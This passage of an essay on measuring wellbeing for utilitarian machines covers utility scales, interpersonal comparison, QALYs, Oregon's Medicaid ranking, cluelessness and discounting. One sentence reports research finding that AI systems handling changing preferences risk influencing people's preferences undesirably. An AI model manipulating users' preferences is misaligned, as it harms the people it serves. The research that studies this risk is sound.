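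Most people would find it absurd to choose the torment, and an act utilitarian can agree. The implication that a day of torment is only twice as bad as a mildly pleasant day is good comes from the scale, not the theory, because the scale's designers spaced five descriptions evenly and put nothing below "very displeasurable". But a designer who extends the scale needs a reason for choosing −50 over −20 or −1,000. At −50, it takes 251 mildly pleasant days to outweigh the torment, and at −1,000 it takes 5,001. Someone who thinks that no number of such days could outweigh it is objecting to adding the scores at all, so no finite score will satisfy them.

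### Pleasure, preferences and lists of goods

A hedonist needs a measure of pleasure and pain. A program could ask people how they feel, or estimate it from their faces, voices or brain activity, but researchers have to check these signals against what people report. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences he wanted while he floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in it, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists reply that people may simply distrust the machine or be attached to the lives they have. The case is less far-fetched for a program that maximises measured pleasure, because it might rank plugging everyone in above every other act.

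Preferences are easier to observe, because people reveal them in what they choose and buy. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that they also suit machine ethics better. He doubts that anyone can define pleasure for every kind of agent without relying on preferences. He adds that preference utilitarianism has an answer to the usual horror stories. A machine that satisfies preferences won't kill people for their organs, or put them in a perfect but boring world, if nobody wants it to. This answer covers only outcomes that nobody wants. If most people want something that a few dread, the machine still has to weigh one group's preferences against the other's.

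The main objection to measuring wellbeing by preference satisfaction is that people can get what they want and be no better off. They may want something because they are misinformed, or want little because they have learned to expect little. Derek Parfit imagined a woman who meets a sick stranger and hopes that he recovers. If he does, and she never hears of it, her preference is satisfied but her life goes no better. Many preference utilitarians therefore count only what people would want for themselves if they were well informed. This improves the theory, but a machine cannot observe such preferences and has to predict them.

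An objective list counts goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Some goods are easy to count, such as years of schooling. But somebody has to choose the list and decide how much friendship a year of schooling is worth. A person could also have everything on the list without benefiting from any of it.

The choice of measure can change the result a good deal. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* describes research for the water company Anglian Water on sewage flooding inside people's homes. Researchers valued the harm at £145,220 per property when they used the fall in flooded customers' life satisfaction, and at £101,500 when they surveyed what customers would pay to avoid flooding. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The guidance notes that the satisfaction figures came from real floods, while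 the survey asked about reducing a hypothetical risk. The designers of a machine meant to minimise such harm would have to specify which measure it should use.

### Three kinds of scale

Even if everyone agreed on what to measure, the numbers could carry different amounts of information. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in 1946:

| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose no information | Example |
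|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Any that keep the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Also how differences compare in size | *u*′ = *au* + *b*, with *a* positive | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also how many times greater one is than another | *u*′ = *au*, with *a* positive | Length |

The five descriptions that Jeremy offers its users form an ordinal scale, but the full formula treats them as a ratio scale by multiplying intensity by duration. This makes sense only if the scale has a true zero, so that any number of neutral days adds nothing.

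An interval scale is enough for adding up the wellbeing of a fixed group of people, provided that one unit represents the same difference in wellbeing for everyone. Raising all of one person's scores by 100 raises the total for every act by 100, so the ranking of the acts stays the same. The zero point does matter when an act affects who will exist or how long they will live.

### Utility from gambles

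In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive an interval scale from a person's preferences. Suppose Dev would rather see a film this evening than go to a concert, and would rather go to the concert than stay in. We give the film a utility of 1 and staying in a utility of 0. We then offer him a choice between the concert for certain and a gamble that gives him the film with probability *p* and otherwise keeps him at home. If he is indifferent when *p* is 1/3, the concert has a utility of 1/3.

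The method works for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she prefers *A* to *C*.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks *B* between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to her as *B*.
- **Independence.** If she prefers *A* to *B*, she also prefers a gamble that gives *A* with some probability and otherwise *C* to one that gives *B* with the same probability and otherwise *C*.

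Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person always prefers the gamble with the greater expected utility, for some utility function *u*. They also proved that her preferences fix *u* only up to a change of the form *u*′ = *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. Such a change makes no difference to her choices, because a gamble with an expected utility of *E* on the old scale has *aE* + *b* on the new one, which leaves the gambles in the same order.

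For one person this freedom is harmless. For two it can reverse the decision. Suppose Dev and Carla will spend the evening together, and multiply Dev's utilities by 6 to get whole numbers:

| | Concert | Film | Staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Dev, with utilities doubled | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Total with Dev's utilities doubled | 14 | 16 | 0 |

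A utilitarian machine sends them to the concert on Dev's original scale and to the film when his scale is doubled, even though nothing about Dev has changed. On both scales the concert is a third of the way from staying in to the film, so his choices between gambles can't show which scale is right.

It is also doubtful that these utilities measure wellbeing at all. Suppose an outcome would give someone a level of wellbeing halfway between her worst and best outcomes. She dislikes risk, so she would give it up for a gamble between those two only if the chance of the best were at least 70%. The outcome's utility is then 0.7 rather than 0.5. That number reflects both how good the outcome is for her and how much she dislikes risk, and we cannot separate the two from her choices between gambles.

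### Comparing one person with another

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot compare the satisfactions of different people, because we can observe what others prefer but can introspect only on our own minds. He told of an official who explained Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that the system could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with him but thought that no experiment could prove him wrong. He considered treating people as equally capable of satisfaction to be an ethical assumption rather than a finding.

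One proposed solution is to rescale each person's scores so that their best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0. Carla then has 1 for the concert and 0.4 for the film, and Dev has 1/3 and 1, so the film wins by a total of 1.4 to 1.33. A machine could easily do this, but the method by definition gives the gap between Carla's best and worst options the same weight as the gap between Dev's, even if she has waited ten years to hear the band and he hardly cares how he spends the evening. The result also depends on options that nobody would choose. If staying in becomes impossible, the concert is Dev's worst option and the film is Carla's, and the two outings tie at 1 each.

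The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest difference in pleasure a person can notice should serve as a common unit. Someone who makes finer distinctions can then count for more, which is close to what the Brahmin claimed. John Harsanyi, another economist, proposed imagining yourself in each person's place and asking whether you would rather be Carla at the film, with her tastes, or Dev at the concert, with his. This produces comparisons, but two judges may disagree, and it is hard to say what would make one of them right.

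Robbins's argument may also rule out too much. People compare strangers' pains all the time, and nobody seriously doubts that one person's broken leg usually hurts more than another's paper cut. The evidence is behaviour, injuries and similar nervous systems, the same kind of evidence people have for thinking that others feel anything. It supports rough comparisons of large differences, but not a choice between 1.4 and 1.33.

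### Finding the preferences in a physical world

These proposals all begin with a known list of people. In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) objects that the physical world does not come with such a list. People and animals are made of the same matter as their surroundings, so a complete formal theory has to define which objects have preferences and what those preferences are.

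He works with cellular automata because they are much simpler than real physics. A cellular automaton is a set of cells, usually a grid, in which each cell is in one of a few states and a fixed rule determines the grid's next state from its current one. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of live and dead cells move, collide and build other patterns. A structure is a pattern on a finite set of cells, and a history *h* is the whole sequence of grid states from the start onwards.

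A utility function *u* gives every possible history a number. Oesterheld treats each such function as a hypothesis about a structure, namely that someone who wanted to maximise *u* chose this structure for the purpose. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the hypothesis:

*P*(*u* | str) = *P*(str | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(str)

Here str means the structure exists at a particular time step. *P*(str | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with the goal *u* would pick this structure, so it is high for structures that serve the goal well. *P*(*u*) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions in some programming language.

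In an example with invented numbers, a pattern clears live cells from the area around it, and either its goal is a clear area (prior 0.2) or it is indifferent to everything (prior 0.8). A chooser who wanted a clear area would pick this pattern with probability 0.3, and an indifferent one with probability 0.01. The probability that the pattern has that goal is then 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 0.88. If many other patterns clear the area equally well, a chooser who wanted a clear area might pick this one with probability only 0.02, which lowers the result to 0.33. This matches the intuition that an object does not have a preference for something that would probably have happened anyway. Oesterheld's own example is entropy, or disorder, which increases around almost everything.

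The welfare of a structure *str* in a history *h* is the sum of *P*(*u* | *str*) × *u*(*h*) over all possible utility functions *u*. The goodness of a history is the sum of the welfare of every structure that exists at any time in it. No structure is excluded in advance, but a stone should make almost no difference, because the most probable hypothesis is that it is indifferent.

This formula gives a precise meaning to "satisfy everyone's preferences" without a list of persons. But nobody can compute the sum, even for a cellular automaton, and in the real world it would require information about every particle. Oesterheld leaves *P*(str | *u*) partly undefined, because defining it requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which one is correct. He also warns that huge numbers of trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Because the sum covers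 every finite set of cells, it includes both a pattern and the same pattern with one extra cell, so it may count what we would call one individual many times.

Oesterheld acknowledges that he does not solve the problem of interpersonal comparison. He notes that *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences but have different weights in a sum, and hopes that deriving everyone's utilities by the same procedure is fair enough. If a chooser would pick the same structures with either goal, the evidence cannot favour *u* over 2*u*, so their relative probabilities under Bayes' rule come entirely from the prior. With the suggested prior, how much an individual's preferences count would then depend partly on which multiple of the utility function is shorter to write in the chosen programming language.

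### Measures in official use

Governments cannot wait for a solution to the problem of measuring wellbeing, so they set the scale by convention. The most widely used unit in health care is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and death counts as 0. A year in poor health counts as less than 1, and as less than 0 if people consider that state worse than death. A treatment that raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years therefore produces 2 QALYs, as many as two extra years in full health.

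In Britain, patients describe their health in a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set turns the answers into a number. NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, is adopting a new value set published in 2026. The values in such a set come from members of the public, who judge how good or bad various states of health would be. The QALY therefore combines a list of items with weights based on the preferences of people who mostly do not have the conditions.

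For many years NICE normally considered a medicine cost-effective if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. NICE (2025) announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000, which has since taken effect and which it expected would allow three to five more recommendations a year. NICE accepts much higher costs for ultra-rare conditions. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The Treasury's figure comes from estimates of what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives, whereas NICE's range is a limit on what the health service will normally pay.

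The Treasury also has a unit for wellbeing in general, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current manual for assessing public spending, still refers officials to the 2021 wellbeing guidance for the value. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor announced no update when an MP asked in June 2026 whether that guidance would change.

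The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the value of a QALY, a year of healthy life, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the guidance assumes that a life at 1 is no better than death. A QALY is then worth 7 WELLBYs, and £70,158 / 7 is about £10,000. The higher estimate uses the statistical relationship between income and life satisfaction, which gives £15,649 for someone on average earnings. The guidance rounds this to £16,000.

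The position of death on the scale is a weak point in the lower estimate. One small survey put it at about 2, which would cut the value of a healthy year from 7 WELLBYs to 6 and so raise the value of a WELLBY to about £11,700. An interval scale is enough to value a small rise in satisfaction, but comparing such rises with extra years of life requires a zero point.

The guidance also says that studies of life satisfaction typically assume that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change is worth the same for everybody. Officials have settled Robbins's problem by stipulating the second assumption. For money, *The Green Book 2026* instead weights a gain in income by the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A pound for a group with half the national median income therefore counts as 2^1.3, or about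 £2.46. The exponent at least has some evidence behind it, because it comes from a review of international studies, but those studies still have to assume that similar people get similar benefits from money.

### Oregon's list

In 1990 Oregon used such numbers to rank nearly all medical treatments. In lecture notes, Baker (1999) traces the ranking to 1987, when the legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, which caused a public outcry. The legislature wanted a defensible way to decide what to cover. It planned to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, an estimated 118,200 more people, and to pay for this by covering fewer services.

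A Health Services Commission of eleven people listed about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment. For each pair it estimated the probability of every outcome with and without the treatment. It gave each outcome a value between 0 for death and 1 for good health, using surveys of what people thought of life in various conditions. A year with chronic pain, stiffness, weakness or numbness, for example, had a value of 0.747. The rest was arithmetic:

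cost per QALY = cost of treatment / ((expected value with treatment − expected value without it) × duration of the benefit)

Removing an inflamed appendix was estimated to cost $122 per QALY. The Commission ranked the pairs of conditions and treatments by this figure, with the cheapest QALYs at the top. The state would pay for treatments in that order until the money ran out. If the figures are accurate, this procedure produces close to the most QALYs the budget can buy, so it is a good approximation to maximising expected value.

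People hated the resulting list. In *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, Baron and Ubel (2001) report that it ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, at about the same level as dental caps for exposed tooth pulp. They use an invented example to show how this can happen. If one treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, and another costs $10,000 and yields 1 QALY, both cost $10,000 per QALY. The formula therefore treats giving the first to a hundred people as just as good a use of money as giving the second to one person. The Commission found the list so counterintuitive that it did not send it to the legislature.

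David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the Commission, thought cost-effectiveness itself was at fault. People feel a duty to save a life in immediate danger even when the money would produce more health elsewhere. A sum of QALYs does not account for this duty, known as the "rule of rescue".

David Eddy, another physician, put more of the blame on how Oregon had applied the method. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, he identified errors in the cost data, vague definitions of the health states, the omission of values such as the rule of rescue, and the misapplication of one particular method. Baker reports that Eddy also defended the exercise, saying that a list which only confirmed what people already believed would be pointless and that some critics had ignored the costs.

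There is good evidence that the data contained errors. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the state's rankings with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. For the 1990 list the correlation was −0.08, or practically zero, so the list was a poor test of ranking by cost-effectiveness. But better data would not remove Hadorn's objection, since even an accurate list would put some minor treatments level with life-saving ones if they were cheap enough.

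Baron and Ubel offered two psychological explanations. One is that people neglect costs when they look at a finished list. In their first experiment, 70 people rated 16 treatments with the costs shown, then saw a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven people wanted to change the ranking, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. The effect was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and the wish to raise it, so it can hardly explain the whole reaction in Oregon.

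The other explanation is that rating scales exaggerate minor problems. In an earlier survey, people rated life with a small, almost painless cyst on the hand at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, this means curing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life. The torment example has the same fault, because a short scale leaves too little room between mild and terrible. Baron and Ubel found that people were less inclined to revise their lists if they had first considered whether each treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death.

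Another method is to ask people for the trade-off directly, for example how many lives saved would be as good as curing 100 people of a condition. Someone who rates a condition halfway between death and health, at 0.5, might still rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. That choice implies a value of at least 0.75 for living with the condition. This method could narrow the gap between the list and people's priorities, but the number would then combine how bad the condition is for the patient with the respondent's view of whom to help first. A utilitarian wants to work out whom to help first from the numbers, and so does not want that view already built into them.

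The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) presents a revised list of 709 pairs of conditions and treatments. The Commission first ranked broad categories of service, with treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top and those that bring little or no improvement at the bottom. It then ordered the pairs in each category by net benefit and moved some by its own judgement. The category ranking drew on public meetings, although 56% of those who attended worked in health care and fewer than 10% had incomes below the poverty line. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that treatment for bacterial pneumonia came first and treatment for babies born without most of their brains came last. In effect, the Commission put saving lives ahead of the calculation and used the numbers mainly to order pairs within each category.

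### The disability objection

The revised plan needed federal approval. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rejected it in August 1992, mainly because it would have violated the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 by discriminating against disabled people (HHS, *Medicaid*, 1992). Oregon removed the survey's quality-of-life ratings from its method and won approval in 1993.

Any system that maximises QALYs can give disabled people lower priority for life-saving treatment. Suppose two people will each live ten more years if a hospital saves them, and one has a permanent disability that gives each year of her life a value of 0.6. Saving her produces 6 QALYs and saving the other person produces 10, so a hospital that maximises QALYs and can save only one will let her die. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" because she suffers the disability and then gets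 lower priority for treatment because of it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) raises the same concern about older people, who may never return to perfect health.

Some defenders blame the ratings. Disabled people often rate their own lives higher than the public does, so the 0.6 may reflect ignorance or prejudice. If the correct value is 0.95, saving her produces 9.5 QALYs and the gap nearly disappears. But then curing her disability would produce only 0.5 QALYs over ten years, instead of 4. The same number determines how much her life counts and how much it is worth spending to cure or prevent her condition, so raising it helps disabled people who need life-saving treatment but hurts those who want a cure.

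Another reply changes the formula to count every added year of life as 1, whatever the patient's health, and to use quality weights only for improvements in health. The hospital then has no reason to prefer either patient. However, a drug that saves people but leaves them in constant pain now scores the same as one that saves them and restores their health, although every patient would choose the second.

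Peter Singer and three colleagues defended the original calculation in 1995. They argued that self-interested people who did not know whether they would be disabled would want health care to produce as many QALYs as possible, because that would give each of them the best prospects. Harris's supporters can answer that a disabled patient already knows she is disabled, and that she has as much to lose as the other patient, since both stand to lose the rest of their lives. More accurate ratings would not settle this disagreement, because if a disability really does make a life go less well, act utilitarianism gives priority to the other patient.

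## Assigning numbers to wellbeing in the future

The hospital in that example knows that both patients would live ten more years and how good those years would be, and it counts the tenth year as much as the first. In most decisions, none of this is settled in advance. Suppose a program has to advise a seaside town on whether to build a flood wall. It must predict whether the sea will flood the town in 2080, estimate how bad a flood would be for the people living there then, and decide whether harm in 2080 counts for less than the same harm today. Better climate science would improve the prediction but would not help with that last decision.

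### Cluelessness

Prediction is a bigger problem for consequentialism than the flood wall suggests, because the theory counts every consequence until the end of time. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this refutes it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

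1. Acts that affect which people will exist have massive and unforeseeable consequences.
2. Many important acts affect this directly, and a great many trivial ones do so eventually.
3. The foreseeable consequences of most such acts are therefore a tiny part of the whole.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever know whether an act is right. This applies even to Hitler's starting the Holocaust, which changed who would exist in later generations.
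6. But we do know that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

The first two steps are hard to deny. If Ana stops for the stranger with the broken-down car, she may delay the drivers behind her by a few seconds. Greaves uses a similar case in *Cluelessness* to explain how such small delays spread from person to person until they change when some couple conceives, so that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of Ana's decision.

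An act's remote effects grow with each generation, whereas Smart thought they die away like ripples on a pond and can usually be ignored. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each unforeseen effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total's typical distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, that distance is about 80 units on average, while a successful repair gains only 6. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

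This is fatal only if rightness depends on actual consequences, as step 4 assumes. With a 0.6 chance of starting the car, stopping had an expected value of 2. Suppose one of two possible children would do a million units more good than the other. Ana has no reason to think that stopping, rather than driving on, would lead to the better child, so the effect contributes 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0, and the expected value is still 2. Using expected value also resolves Hitler's case, because the foreseeable consequences were monstrous and the unforeseeable ones gave no reason to expect anything better.

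Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that our evidence does not distinguish. In its general form the principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you might give "red" a probability of 1/2, because it is either red or not red, or 1/10, because you can think of ten colours. Greaves answers that a restricted version must still be true, since medical statistics depends on similar reasoning. In Ana's case, every story in which stopping leads to a future dictator is matched by an equally plausible one in which driving on does. I find no comparable match in the book example, where "not red" is a larger category than "red".

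Lenman also asks what could justify going by expected value if nobody knows that doing so produces better results. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, replies that we have good statistical reason to expect certain patterns of action to have better consequences, even if we cannot trace any single act's effects.

### When the unknown effects do not match

Greaves thinks the reply from expected value works for cases like Ana's, which she calls simple cluelessness, but not for what she calls complex cluelessness. In complex cases, we have some reason to think that one act's remote effects would be systematically better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

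Her main example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the lives saved. But saving children also changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad, and foreign funding might reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. There are no matching opposite arguments to cancel these out.

One answer is to settle on a best guess for each probability and maximise expected value as usual, and the other is to admit a range of probabilities. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified choice between a charity that provides bed nets to prevent malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The value for future generations is −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they last.

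| | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Wishes | 1 − 100 = −99 | 1 + 50 = 51 |

If the donor pays for wishes, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected value is 0.3 × −99 + 0.7 × 51 = 6. If she pays for nets, the probability is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, because a larger population might use more resources, and the expected value is between 15 and −60. The nets are better only if the probability is below 0.36, so the range doesn't determine which donation is better. A program that used a single best guess would recommend nets at 0.35 and wishes at 0.37, although nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish these probabilities.

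Greaves compares three rules for choosing with such a range. A liberal rule permits an act unless some other act is better on every probability in the range, so it permits both donations. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act is better on any probability in the range, so it permits neither, much as Harm Avoidance permitted nothing in the burning building. The third rule leaves it indeterminate whether either donation is permissible. Greaves finds this third rule the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable. However, a machine could not use any of the three to pick a charity.

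Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", or setting aside the effects we are clueless about. Here that removes future generations, and the nets come out ahead by 10 to 1. They develop two versions. One, bottom-up bracketing, compares the acts for each affected person separately and drops anyone for whom it is unclear which act is better. This can go badly wrong. In an invented case, act A gives 10 units to Ben if a coin lands heads and to Dev if it lands tails. Act B gives 7 to Dev on heads or to Ben on tails, and 1 to Carla either way. Nobody knows how biased the coin is, so it is unclear which act is better for Ben or for Dev. Dropping them both leaves only Carla, and B is better for her, so the method favours B. Yet A produces a total of 10 however the coin lands, and B only 8.

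Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so the method selects A. Kollin and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but both versions can rank acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They add a rule for sequences of choices, meant to stop an agent from following this circle and giving up value for nothing. Bracketing also changes the theory, because a consequentialist who uses it no longer counts all the consequences.

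Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the co-authors, has since argued that we are unaware of so many possible consequences that the total consequences never justify preferring one act to another. In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, held a competition for replies, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won with an argument about acts that are not best on any probability in the range. Suppose A is worth 10 if resources run out and 0 if they last, B is worth 0 if they run out and 10 if they last, and C is worth 4 either way. If the probability that resources run out could be anything, neither A nor B has a higher expected value than C across the whole range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 on every probability, so C is ruled out.

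Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, suggested replacing the yes-or-no comparison with degrees. One formula takes the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected values and divides it by half their combined width. For the two charities this gives (6 − (−22.5)) / 37.5 = 0.76 in favour of wishes. Lowering the upper limit of the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 reverses the result, giving 0.2 in favour of nets. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the limits of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, and this example supports his objection.

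The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a larger prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is only weak evidence against the replies, because two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Clifton, co-wrote the bracketing paper.

Complex cluelessness comes from a lack of evidence rather than from an inconsistency in consequentialism. It also affects any theory that gives consequences some weight, and Greaves points out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children raises the same difficulty. But when it is unclear which act has the best consequences, someone who also believes in duties may still have a reason to act, whereas an act utilitarian has no other basis for choosing.

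### Predicting how people will feel

Even if the program knew exactly what would happen to the town, it would still have to estimate what living through it would be like. Asking people to imagine this is unreliable. In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or failing to get a permanent post. The professors expected a large difference, but among former assistant professors who had already been through the decision, those who got the post were not reliably happier than those who didn't.

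Other research found a similar error in predictions about illness. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were much the same, but the healthy people expected to be far less happy on dialysis than the patients were. This error may affect the QALY, because its weights come from the general public.

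Researchers dispute the size of the error. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people often predict how they will feel about an event, while researchers later ask them how they feel in general, which makes the predictions look worse than they are. Long-term studies have found lasting falls in life satisfaction after severe disability, so a machine could not assume that everyone's life satisfaction recovers.

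Other people's reports of an experience can help predict how much someone will enjoy it. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his profile and photograph. A machine with access to many people's reports could make such predictions on a large scale. It would have less evidence for experiences that nobody has had yet, or for people whose lives differ greatly from ours.

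### Preferences that the act will change

A preference utilitarian faces a further problem, because an act can change the preferences by which we would judge it. Suppose a music service can play Dev either pop or jazz for a year. He now gives pop a score of 5 and jazz a 2. A year of pop would leave those scores unchanged, but after a year of jazz he would give jazz an 8 and pop a 1. Pop is better by his present preferences, 5 to 2, but jazz is better by the preferences he would have after each option, 8 to 5. Both calculations use the same prediction, and the instruction to satisfy preferences does not specify which preferences to use.

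Measuring wellbeing only by people's present preferences would count against much of education, since people often come to value things they did not want to learn about. But if later preferences are used, a machine is rewarded for making people easy to please. Parfit imagined someone who gets you addicted to a drug that brings no pleasure, only a strong desire each morning for another dose, and then supplies it for life. This would satisfy thousands of your strong desires, but most people think you would be no better off.

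Parfit's remedy was to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, and few people would prefer the life of the addict. This solves the problem of the drug, but preferences about a whole life can change too. A man who wants to remain childless may become a father and be glad of it, though he would have been equally glad to stay childless. In 2024 the computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal ways for an AI system to take changing preferences into account. They found that each either risked leading the system to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. A hedonist avoids this problem by counting pleasure whether or not anyone wanted it beforehand, but then has no objection to a machine that changes people's tastes to make them happier.

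### Discounting because later people are richer

Economists have two reasons for valuing future goods less than present ones. The first is that if people become richer, an extra pound will benefit each of them less. The second is pure time preference, which counts wellbeing itself for less because it comes later. An act utilitarian can accept the first reason without changing the theory, but the second conflicts with counting everyone equally.

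Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the value function that most of the literature uses. Written as a sum over years, it is:

*V* = Σ Δ(*t*) × *N*(*t*) × *u*(*c*(*t*))

*N*(*t*) is the number of people alive in year *t*, *c*(*t*) is how much each consumes, and *u* turns consumption into wellbeing. Δ(*t*) is the weight given to wellbeing in that year. It is always 1 without pure time preference, and e^(−δ*t*) with pure time preference at rate δ.

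Suppose consumption grows at a yearly rate *g*, so that people in year *t* consume e^(*gt*) times as much as people do now. A number η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its benefit. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The Treasury's exponent of 1.3 for weighting incomes plays the same role. An extra pound in year *t* therefore brings e^(−η*gt*) times as much wellbeing as a pound now, and Δ(*t*) multiplies this by e^(−δ*t*). The product is e^(−(δ + η*g*)*t*), so the discount rate for goods is:

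*r* = δ + η*g*

This is the Ramsey formula, after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Even with no pure time preference, growth of 2% and an η of 2 give a rate of 4%. A French official report of 2005 derived its rate for the first 30 years from these figures.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The choice of rate dominated a dispute about climate change. In a review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, found the need less urgent. According to Greaves, almost all of this disagreement comes from their discount rates. She gives these inputs:

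| | Pure time preference (δ) | η | Growth (*g*) | Discount rate (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% |

The philosopher John Broome, in Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change*, puts Nordhaus's rate higher, at roughly 6%. Suppose the rate is 5.5% and climate change will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years. At 1.4% the loss counts as 1 trillion / 1.014^100, or about $249 billion today. At 5.5% it counts as about $4.7 billion. A government that uses the lower rate should be willing to spend over fifty times as much to prevent the same loss.

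On Greaves's figures, pure time preference explains only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two economists' discount rates. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's 0.1%, his discount rate would still have been 4.1%. The rest of the difference comes from their assumptions about growth and η. Growth has to be predicted, but η can reflect an ethical judgement as well as a fact about how much people benefit from money, because someone who thinks that benefits to richer people matter less will choose a higher value.

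Nordhaus took his discount rate from financial markets. One democratic argument for this is that interest rates show how people themselves trade present goods against future ones, so economists should not impose their own ethics. Broome replies that people borrow and lend partly out of impatience, which is not a judgement about what future wellbeing is worth. He adds in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) that future generations do not take part in today's markets, so market rates leave out the preferences of many of the people affected.

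A better argument for looking at market returns is that if another investment would yield 5% a year, a climate project that yields 3% leaves the future with less than it could have had. Greaves points out that this answers a different question, because the climate project can be worse than the other investment and still be better than spending the money on ourselves. The argument is therefore a reason to choose the other investment, not a reason to do neither.

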